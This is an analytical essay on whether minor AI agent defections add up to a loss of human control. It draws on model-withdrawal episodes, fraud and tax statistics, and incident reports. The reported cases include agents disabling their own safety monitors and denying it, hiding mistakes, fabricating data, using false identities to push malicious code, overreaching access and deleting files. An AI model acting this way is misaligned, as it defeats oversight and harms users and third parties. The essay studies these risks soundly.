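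Defenders of the argument can reply that owners compete with each other. A company director who overrides profitable systems may lose the business to one who doesn't, and a general who insists on human decisions may lose to a faster army. Each would be formally in command but unable to choose differently. I find this persuasive while competition is fierce, but less so if one owner wins outright or a few survivors can make a deal, because they could then choose differently.

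*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. This assumption may be wrong, because a society with mass unemployment or failing institutions might stop supplying the money and political consent that AI development needs.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument only partly supports the accumulation view. It explains how small losses of control could add up, but most of those losses would come from useful work that people asked for rather than from defections. Small defections such as the unreadable program might speed up the process or make it harder to reverse.

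### Two attempts to withdraw a model

How hard it is to remove an AI system is partly an empirical question, and two recent withdrawals help with it.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users complained at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions people whose workflows broke, and many others had grown attached to the old model. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model.

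OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after the first attempt. By then, Techzine reports, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it. Developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and some users were building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI had full technical control of the model throughout, but the prospect of upsetting customers delayed its retirement.

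The US government had a harder time removing Anthropic's model, Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering most federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately. PBS (2026) reported that he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already embedded in military platforms. The Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services stopped within days, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026).

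At the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's models, with exemptions only for critical operations that had no viable alternative.

Early reports suggested that replacing Claude would be slow and expensive. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a contracting firm estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff were already doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel, and developers had lost a coding tool they relied on. Some users were delaying the switch in the hope that the dispute would end. Maven, a platform that supplies intelligence analysis and helps with targeting, contained workflows that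 programmers had built with Anthropic's tools.

The move went faster than that estimate. By 10 September, about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and Maven had moved "months ago", according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department has confirmed that it has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The process took a little over seven months and ran about a month past the deadline. A Korean summary of a BBC report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

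Michael told reporters that the change had "been great" and that relying on one model had been a mistake. He was defending his own department's policy, so his account may be too positive. These reports also measure the removal's effects mainly in time and lost productivity, so its financial cost is hard to estimate.

The Pentagon had a direct order from the president, large resources and rival companies eager to take over the work, advantages that other organisations might lack. Its staff had also used Claude for only a short time. Anthropic announced its main defence contract in July 2025, so people who went back to Excel in March 2026 probably still remembered their old methods. A department that had relied on AI agents for ten years might not have been able to go back.

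Most importantly, the Pentagon replaced one company's models with other companies' models. Nobody tried to remove AI from the same work, which would have been a much harder test. The episode is good evidence that a determined government can stop depending on a single model, but only weak evidence about whether it could stop depending on AI.

### Which effects are hardest to undo

Stolen resources are probably the easiest to recover once somebody finds them. The insurer can cancel a server in minutes and change a password the same afternoon, though it may never get back money that has left the company. Stopping a disobedient agent is usually easy too, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. For example, the insurer can reopen claims that nobody reviewed only if it knows which ones they were. Entrenchment is easier to see than either, since managers generally know which systems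 they rely on, but it is the hardest to undo and gets harder with time.

Entrenchment is also the effect that depends least on a bad motive, because an agent can become indispensable by working well. An agent can avoid correction without a hostile aim too, by putting its task first or misreading an instruction, and this is mostly what the shutdown experiments seem to have found. By contrast, a resource such as a forgotten server costs money but does nothing, so it becomes dangerous only if some system or person has a use for it.

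This pattern is a problem for the accumulation view because well-behaved systems would also produce the effects most likely to last, and a company can reverse within hours the effects that most clearly require misaligned systems.

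## The case that small defections stay a manageable cost

On the nuisance view, uncoordinated minor defections never become more than a tolerable nuisance. An insurer that can cancel a stolen server in minutes may tolerate such thefts indefinitely, as shops tolerate shoplifting. Four arguments support this view, though most of the writers who made them were addressing other questions. Paul Christiano describes conditions under which retraining keeps damage small. Institutions have also survived constant fraud and tax evasion. Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems would usually gain more from trade than from seizing power, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want societies to become better at absorbing harm.

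### When retraining is enough

Christiano makes much of the case that small defections add up, but his *Low stakes alignment* (2021) also gives an exact condition under which small misbehaviour stays small. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. No small set of decisions can then do irreversible harm before people notice and correct it. For the condition to hold, all the AI systems in the world must be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from humans.

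Suppose the insurer's claims agent saw few storm claims in training and settles them badly. Staff grade a sample of its decisions, and further training makes the better ones more likely. When a new kind of claim arrives, the agent gets it wrong again until the training data include enough examples. The harm from these mistakes is limited by how much damage one decision can do and how many decisions the agent makes before retraining takes effect. The same process works on an agent that skips human review, even if nobody foresaw the fault, as long as the graders notice it.

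Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, of the order of *ρk√T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from the results. If the worst decision loses $100 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the total loss over a million decisions is about $10 million, or $10 per decision, leaving aside a constant factor. Over a hundred million decisions, it is about $100 million, or $1 per decision. The total loss keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions.

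Christiano measures the cost of a decision, *ρ*, by supposing that the system behaves perfectly from then on, so *ρ* includes all the later consequences of the decision as well as the immediate damage. A forgotten server costs forty dollars a month until somebody cancels it, while an unreadable premium program leads to years of dependence. *ρ* would be larger still for a decision that crossed a decisive threshold. If a thousand insurers can safely forget how to price policies by hand, but the next one to forget makes recovery impossible, then *ρ* is enormous for that last decision, however ordinary it looks. The low-stakes condition therefore rules out by assumption the outcome that proponents of the accumulation view fear. The nuisance view is true if the condition holds, but whether it holds is an empirical question.

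Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and in 2021 he knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted this.

A bigger difficulty is that the graders must be able to recognise a bad decision. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any large change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. He writes that things could still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people could not understand any of the pieces. Retraining would not help, because the graders would approve each step, teaching the system to take more of them. Redwood Research has described models that make sloppy results look good, so a later comment on Christiano's post, which declared the low-stakes problem mostly solved, seems premature for work that is hard to check.

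### Losses that institutions live with

Few institutions meet Christiano's condition perfectly, yet most survive steady losses from dishonesty. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly studies occupational fraud, which people commit against their own employers. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year.

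This figure is expert opinion, not a measurement. ACFE surveyed its members online between July and September 2025 and got 2,402 usable answers, each describing the largest case the examiner had recently investigated. Examiners also gave 5 per cent in 2014, according to Security Magazine (2014), and in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). Fraud may have been that steady, or examiners may be repeating a familiar number. Known losses are lower, at just over 1 per cent of revenue in ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies 2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025), though respondents guessed that a typical company loses between 2 and 4 per cent.

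The data on tax evasion are better. In October 2024 the US Internal Revenue Service projected that Americans had failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, about 15 per cent of what they owed. It expected late payments and enforcement to recover $90 billion of this, leaving $606 billion unpaid. The amount not paid on time had grown by $200 billion since 2014–16, but the economy had grown at a similar rate, so the share of tax paid on time had hardly changed.

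Some of this steadiness comes from the IRS's method, which mostly projects the behaviour found in audits for 2014 to 2016 onto later years, so a recent change in honesty would barely show. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* explains that the next update, due in autumn 2025, is late. The longer record is more reassuring, since the share of tax paid on time is slightly higher than it was two decades ago, according to the Cato Institute's *New IRS tax gap estimate*.

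Not all of the tax gap is dishonest, since it includes mistakes and late payments, much as a count of agents' misbehaviour would include slips. *Tax Fraud* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates deliberate fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or 2 to 6 per cent of the tax owed. According to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*, the head of the IRS objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad.

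Losses like these tend to level off, partly because opportunities are limited. Johnson writes that Americans report wages with 99 per cent accuracy because employers also report them and withhold the tax. Where the IRS gets little or no information from third parties, as with some rental and farm income, people misreport about 55 per cent of it. Organisations also respond to losses, and 80 per cent of those in ACFE's study changed their controls after a fraud. At some point, further enforcement costs more than it saves. Closing the tax gap entirely would be very expensive and would punish some honest people by mistake, so governments tolerate part of it.

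The level of cheating depends on people continuing to enforce the rules. KMUW's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the United States' IRS cut its enforcement and collection staff by 27 per cent in fiscal 2025, and revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. The larger effect may come later, because audits work mainly by deterring people from cheating. Tax lawyers in Hindustan Times' *America's New Tax Mantra* already say that clients and promoters of tax shelters are more eager to cut corners.

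Total tax payments still rose by 4.2 per cent that year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, although inflation and growth push them up in most years. The Budget Lab at Yale, which former Biden administration officials run, estimates that the staff cuts will lose $643 billion in revenue over a decade. Spread evenly, that would make the annual tax gap about 9 per cent larger than in 2022. If the estimate is right, weaker enforcement raises losses without causing a collapse. That would fit the nuisance view, but it is too early to tell, and employers have kept withholding tax from wages throughout.

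### How AI agents differ from dishonest employees

People correcting AI systems have several advantages over employers dealing with dishonest staff. An employer who catches a thief can dismiss only that thief, but a developer who finds a fault in a model can retrain it and replace every copy. Developers can also inspect an agent in ways no employer could inspect a clerk, such as reading a complete log of its actions or running a copy through the same situation a thousand times. ACFE found that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. If the insurer kept good logs and checked them, it could find most misuse of servers much sooner.

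Copying also spreads faults, so a thousand copies of a dishonest agent may all be dishonest, whereas an insurer can infer little about other clerks from one clerk's dishonesty. An agent that works a hundred times as fast as a clerk could also fit a year of fraud into four days.

Some ordinary defences against fraud may not work on AI systems. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's study, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An office staffed mostly by AI agents would have fewer people to notice misconduct, and the agents might not report each other. It is also unclear whether punishment deters models. A taxpayer may become more honest after hearing about somebody else's audit, whereas retraining works by changing what the retrained model tends to do.

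The ratio of misaligned AI systems to honest workers may matter most. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said that a bad employee was not a terrible comparison for a misaligned AI system, but that there might one day be ten bad employees for every human. Fraud stays at a tolerable level partly because honest people do most of the work, including catching fraudsters. If machines did nearly all the work and many of them were misaligned, the comparison with fraud would offer little reassurance. It fits best while AI agents are still a minority of the workforce or most of them are reliable.

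### Why an AI system might prefer to bargain

Most people who cheat on their taxes don't want to overthrow the government. Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, thinks AI systems would usually have good reason not to want this either, even if nobody shared their aims. He summarised his argument in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024).

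An AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible could fight everyone else for the world's steel, or it could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the proceeds on paperclips. War destroys wealth and gives everyone else a reason to resist, including other AI systems whose plans a conquest would ruin. The plot might also leak or fail, and the others might then shut the system down. Barnett argues that a system with any aversion to risk would often do better by trading, unless it is powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. He also sees no strong reason for AI systems to unite against humans, and thinks a future war could have people and AI systems on both sides.

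The usual argument for takeover is that powerful agents have reason to seize control from others whose values they do not share. Barnett adds that if this were always true, people would have tried to seize control from one another far more often than they have.

Erich Grunewald replied that the Neanderthals went extinct largely because of human activity, even though violence also harmed the humans, who had no single leader and often fought each other. Barnett accepted that a population can lose out in this way, but denied that it happens by default whenever a more intelligent population has different values. The comparison is weaker because the Neanderthals shared no courts or contracts with humans. But a legal system protects people only while the stronger parties find it worth keeping. AI systems might find it worth keeping, since each generation will in time face newer and more capable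 ones, and could want laws that protect owners who can no longer compete.

The bargaining argument also works only if AI systems have a lawful way to get what they want. The insurer's agent cannot own money or sign a lease, so if it wants a server for its own purposes, it can only defect or go without. Barnett's paperclip system had to win the right to own its labour before it could trade.

An agent also risks much less in a minor defection than in a takeover, since no coalition forms against an agent that keeps a forty-dollar server. Carlsmith says his framework for weighing a takeover also applies to milder forms of power-seeking, such as interfering with shutdown. Suppose the agent gains one unit of value if it keeps the server undetected and loses five if it is caught. Defection then benefits the agent on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in six. The same agent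 might never consider a takeover with much worse odds and far greater potential losses. Similarly, many people who would never join a coup leave cash income off their tax returns.

If Barnett is right, there should be few revolts and a lot of petty cheating. The nuisance view still needs an argument that the cheating doesn't build up. Carlsmith notes that a takeover might begin with systems that want only a little more freedom or a few more resources, although he expects that some of them would at some point aim at takeover directly.

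Even peaceful bargaining might leave people with little. Barnett imagines AI systems that lawfully outcompete humans and end up with almost all the wealth, and he doesn't think this would be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, feared that such systems might go on to reduce people's rights by legitimate means, and then their numbers, until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve. That would be disempowerment even if no AI system had ever broken a rule. Barnett's argument is a reason to expect fewer seizures of power, but not to expect that people will stay in control.

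### Making society harder to damage

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on AI systems' goals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with earlier technologies that transformed society over decades. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever the cause, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to stop a superintelligence from escaping control would make things much worse.

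*AI as Normal Technology* classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk", according to a summary of the same title, because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. The essay favours stronger defences where harm would occur, such as email filters, computer security and checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. It opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands (nonproliferation), partly because a few heavily guarded systems create single points of failure.

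This approach suits minor defections because it doesn't require anyone to know why an agent misbehaved. Alibaba's firewall flagged the cryptocurrency mining before anyone knew an agent was responsible, and it would have flagged the same traffic from a thief. Resilience can also reduce entrenchment. If the insurer keeps two employees who can price policies by hand, and tests the old program every year, its pricing agent is much less likely to become indispensable. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because rival companies could take over the work.

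The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of resilience policy from the essay: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical skills and government capacity any defence would need, those that do good however AI develops, and those that assume AI stays under human control. That assumption is reasonable if AI is a normal technology, but a policy that depends on it cannot be evidence that people will keep control.

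Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about gradual harms from people who use AI for their own ends than from AI systems with goals of their own. They mention attempts to undermine democracy and business practices that widen inequality, and they would respond by preventing power and resources from concentrating. This would also help against some accumulated defections, since an agent that made itself irreplaceable at one firm would have no leverage over the others.

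But small harms can also wear down the capacity to absorb further ones, as in the accumulative hypothesis of Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). If the insurer dismisses its two manual pricers to save money, nothing goes wrong that year, but the company has lost its means of recovery and its accounts record this as a saving. Resilience therefore supports the nuisance view only if people keep paying for it through long periods when they don't seem to need it, and competition gives them reasons to stop.

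Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In June 2026 their newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." The two are also writing a book on the subject, expected in 2027, according to 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

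*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already falsified some of these predictions or soon will, though it grants that the original is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Persuasion matters here because a manager has to decide whether to correct an agent, and an agent that argues better than the manager may talk its way out of correction. The same risk applies to a firewall, because people set its rules.

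### What the nuisance view concedes

Supporters of the nuisance view can accept that minor defections do harm. GAO accepts that nobody can eliminate fraud, and 56 per cent of the organisations in ACFE's study recovered none of their losses. Even GAO's low estimate of US tax fraud, $116 billion a year, is about eighty times Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of control, yet the US government still collects taxes. The nuisance view could still be right even if defections by AI agents cost as much every year, bankrupted some firms and never stopped.

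The case that small defections stay manageable depends on the harm being reversible. Christiano's bound helps only if no decision can do enormous lasting harm and the graders can recognize bad work. The comparison with fraud depends on enforcement continuing and most enforcers being honest. Barnett's argument requires that AI systems can get much of what they want by lawful means, and that no group of them is strong enough to win easily. Resilience depends on people keeping skills and spare capacity that look wasteful in an ordinary year.

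These assumptions could fail together. An insurer that hands its auditing to AI agents may lose the staff who could evaluate those agents, the employees who would have reported a fraud, and the people who could have run the business without AI agents.

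## What small defections have been observed, and whether their effects lasted

The insurer's agents are invented, but since late 2025 users, testers and AI companies have described hundreds of real agents doing similar things. These accounts give a fair idea of what small defections look like, but much weaker evidence of how often agents defect and what effects remain afterwards.

### Reports from users

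The largest collection of reported incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs with UK government funding. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. A program searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention an AI system alongside words suggesting deception or alarm and include an image or a link to a conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, it collected about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9 on the strength and credibility of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After the team merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

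The researchers count a case as an incident if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behaviour such as open disobedience. To score 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot in which scheming or something close to it looks more likely than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence may be partial and the behaviour minor. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and none scored 9.

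Two experts checked the scoring by rating 52 of the posts. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude therefore scores posts about as consistently as a person does, but neither can see what the user left out of the screenshot. Some incidents are not defections. One is closer to misuse: a stranger persuaded an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund to hand over tokens worth about $270,000.

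Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not explain the whole increase. But people may also have used agents more, since developers released several widely used ones during those months. If agents worked five times as many hours in the last month as in the first, they did not misbehave more often per hour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure hours worked or tasks attempted, so it cannot show whether the rate of misbehaviour rose.

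News outlets around the world reported later figures as evidence of a sharp rise. The Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, including more than 300 in July, almost twice the June total, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Hindustan Times reports 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March.

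July's increase looks less dramatic when compared with the spring figures. The month's total was close to the 319 incidents of February and March, so the count had roughly halved by June and then recovered. People probably used agents more in July than in March, so the number of reports per hour of work may have fallen. OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and the publicity may have made users more willing to post. A count of reports on X can't show which of these things happened.

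The true total is almost certainly higher. An incident enters the database only if a user notices it and chooses to post about it publicly, and most users who do are software developers. Many company employees can't share their transcripts. This undercounting matters most for the accumulation view, because users can't report defections that an agent successfully hides from them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of what public sources can reveal about loss of control, concludes that these sources are useful but limited.

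Most of the effects Shaffer Shane and colleagues found were limited in scope, low in severity or easy to undo. They attribute this to the agents working mostly with code and data, where people keep backups and old versions. But one coding agent deleted an entire system holding two and a half years of students' work. Another misunderstood a request to clear some temporary files and wiped a user's drive, including years of photographs.

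These more serious cases are also among the least convincing examples of defection. The researchers say that poor understanding may explain the worst losses better than any covert aim.

### Tests on the open internet

In July 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real projects or people online, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in all, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the 19 actions.

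Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is not a failure rate for products on sale, because the researchers had left the internet open and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The task was also a cybersecurity challenge, which rewards breaking into things, unlike ordinary work such as settling insurance claims. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two, but without the number of runs for each model, it is hard to tell which is more likely to misbehave.

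Nobody told the agents in these tests to deceive a maintainer, which answers a common objection to laboratory findings, that researchers coax models into bad behaviour. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the Institute said it had not previously seen such risks appear so clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world".

An AI company found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, a rate about 1,900 times lower than the Institute's. This figure deserves less weight because it comes from the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, which does not name the company and was summarizing an article sponsored by a security firm. Both rates could still be accurate, since the tasks, the safeguards and the threshold for calling something an incident could all have differed. Even a rate therefore means little without a description of the test conditions, and neither of these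 covers agents working for ordinary customers.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

In September 2026 OpenAI published reports on six cases of misbehaviour by its own models, along with a procedure for publishing more. Any employee can now flag a case. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

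Most of the six cases were small, and several involved concealment. An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of the summaries it used to continue its own work, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models hid mistakes from users in similar summaries. Another model was asked for a county's earnings figures. It used an access key exposed online, still couldn't find the figures, and made them up.

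In a fourth case, a model had correctly worked out a list of large lakes but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. OpenAI discovered this in May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In the other two cases, agents passed information to each other through channels they were not supposed to use.

By late September OpenAI's page listed nine cases, and the company said it had investigated others (Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* describes several of the nine). Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI had also begun notifying dozens of outside organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their systems in unwanted ways. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing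 ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* cites unnamed sources who said AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. That number includes routine internal tests, and nobody has published the list.

Two cases in October bear directly on whether people can correct AI systems. On 3 October, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the company's chat system, switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The company could not say whether its models were following instructions too zealously or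 tended to avoid monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI was affected, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

The October cases weaken a reassuring finding about monitoring from earlier in the year. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 44 cases in the catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 combined overreach with deception, and five involved steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. If an agent removes its monitor, even by accident, routine monitoring may not catch what it does next.

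The cause of a defection can be hard to identify. In a case disclosed on 18 November, an agent lost the earlier context of its task and then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions.

### What counts as an incident

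On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined a *control incident*. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the definition. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to take, and these actions compromise explicit or implicit rules, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

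Much of this definition matches that of a minor defection, but it refers to "implicit" rules instead of overseers' evident wishes. It also excludes misuse, because it counts an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as acting on instructions. Investigators who have only a record of the agent's actions may find that exclusion hard to apply.

The word "significant" is more of a problem for testing the accumulation view. The insurer's forty-dollar server and most of the Observatory's cases would probably not qualify. The agencies also wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents, and reporting is voluntary except where other laws require it, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. Even a complete national record built on this definition could contain hardly any of the small defections that matter here, unless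 companies interpreted "near-miss" broadly.

Counts in unofficial databases differ just as much. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls, according to ITWeb. The Orca AI Incident Archive held 354 records in September 2026, but that total includes research findings and policy news (Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件*, 2026). Only 127 records involved confirmed damage, and 25 involved agents that had run out of control. The security company Manifold counted 59 public reports from July 2025 to September 2026 of agents doing harm that their operators did not intend (IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*).

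Counts of roughly the same phenomenon therefore range from 25 to 1,600. None of these databases gives how many hours agents worked.

### Twelve cases

Individual cases are more informative than the totals. The twelve below include most of the cases that may have had a lasting effect, so they are not a representative sample. The motives are inferred from what each agent did. "Not reported" means the source in the last column does not give enough information to tell.

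| What the agent did | Apparent motive | How people found out | Was the effect reversed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took another gym member's place in the queue for a class | Finishing the task | Not reported | No | Eastern Eye |
| Deleted or archived hundreds of emails despite orders to stop | Finishing the task | The user saw it happening | Not reported | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| Published harmful software in a public library and carried on when told to stop | Unclear | The user noticed | No, the user could not remove it | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
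| Published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code | Finishing the task | The maintainer wrote about it | Not reported | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| Used another agent's account after losing its own access | Keeping access | A post on X | Not reported | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| Opened an email account using its user's address and began getting an access key for itself | Unclear | The user told it to stop | Not reported | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
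| Recommended a design that would keep it at the centre of a system | Keeping influence | The user questioned it | Not reported | Shaffer Shane and colleagues |
| Used false identities to press for the acceptance of malicious code | Finishing the task | The testers investigated | Nothing to reverse, as the maintainer refused | Eurasia Review |
| Published a secret access key while seeking another team's work | Finishing the task | A researcher noticed before the automatic alert | Yes, OpenAI disabled the keys | Playtech |
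| Entered an Australian Medicare portal without permission | Finishing the task | OpenAI reviewed old activity 54 days later | No, it had already opened private files | Mediafax |
| Reached an outside chatbot from a closed training environment | Finishing the task | A monitor flagged it after about 15 minutes | Mostly, as OpenAI stopped the run and closed the gap | Mediafax |
| Removed its own monitor and denied it | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | The Korea Times |

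In seven of the twelve cases, the agent seems to have been trying to finish its task. It seems to have wanted to keep access or influence in only two, and even those are doubtful. An agent's account of its own motives is poor evidence without supporting logs. In one of the two cases, the agent recommended itself as the centre of a system and admitted to a "control bias" only after its user challenged it, and chatbots often agree with accusations.

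The two motives also overlap more than the table suggests, as instrumental convergence predicts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent with read-only access to a project's files that gave itself permission to change them. It may have wanted only to complete the job, but it ended up with more power than its operator had allowed.

The gym booking is the clearest case of an effect that nobody reversed. An Australian man used a personal agent called OpenClaw to get into a popular class. Without telling him, the agent removed another member from the waiting list. It later apologised but could not restore that person's position. In Anadolu's version, the agent broke into the booking system, reserved further ahead than the gym allowed and cancelled somebody else's reservation. In both versions, a stranger lost a place because the agent went too far in serving its user.

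This effect can be permanent for the person who suffers it and still contribute nothing to a loss of control, because it does not build up. The agent kept no resource it could reuse, nobody became dependent on it, and the gym could correct its booking system the next day. Even if a million people lost their places in exercise classes this way, humanity would be no less able to switch agents off.

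By contrast, removing the monitor harmed nobody, and an engineer could presumably restore it in minutes. But while it is missing, the next defection is harder to detect. Of the twelve cases, this comes closest to the mechanism the accumulation view requires.

For six of the twelve, including that one, the source does not report whether anyone reversed the effect. Users who post a screenshot of an alarming exchange rarely return months later to say whether they recovered their files or found an extra account still open. The two views disagree about whether such effects last, and this is where public knowledge is most limited.

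### Faulty instructions, publicity or a rising trend

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, sees most of these events as specification failures, in which an agent pursues the goal it was given in a way the person who set it did not intend. He told Anadolu that such incidents should not all count as evidence of "rogue AI", and that AI has not begun improving too fast for anyone to control. He also suspects the companies' motives, because alarming stories about their models advertise the models' capabilities and may win the companies a central place in future regulation. A columnist for Sify went further, arguing that no AI is scheming and accusing many AI makers of doing so themselves.

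Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard's Kennedy School, finds the publicity explanation harder to believe as cases accumulate. The UK institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests after some people had dismissed the Hugging Face attack as marketing. "It went from, oh, that's interesting, to it's happening everywhere," he said. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Observatory also disputes that misaligned behaviour occurs only in testing.

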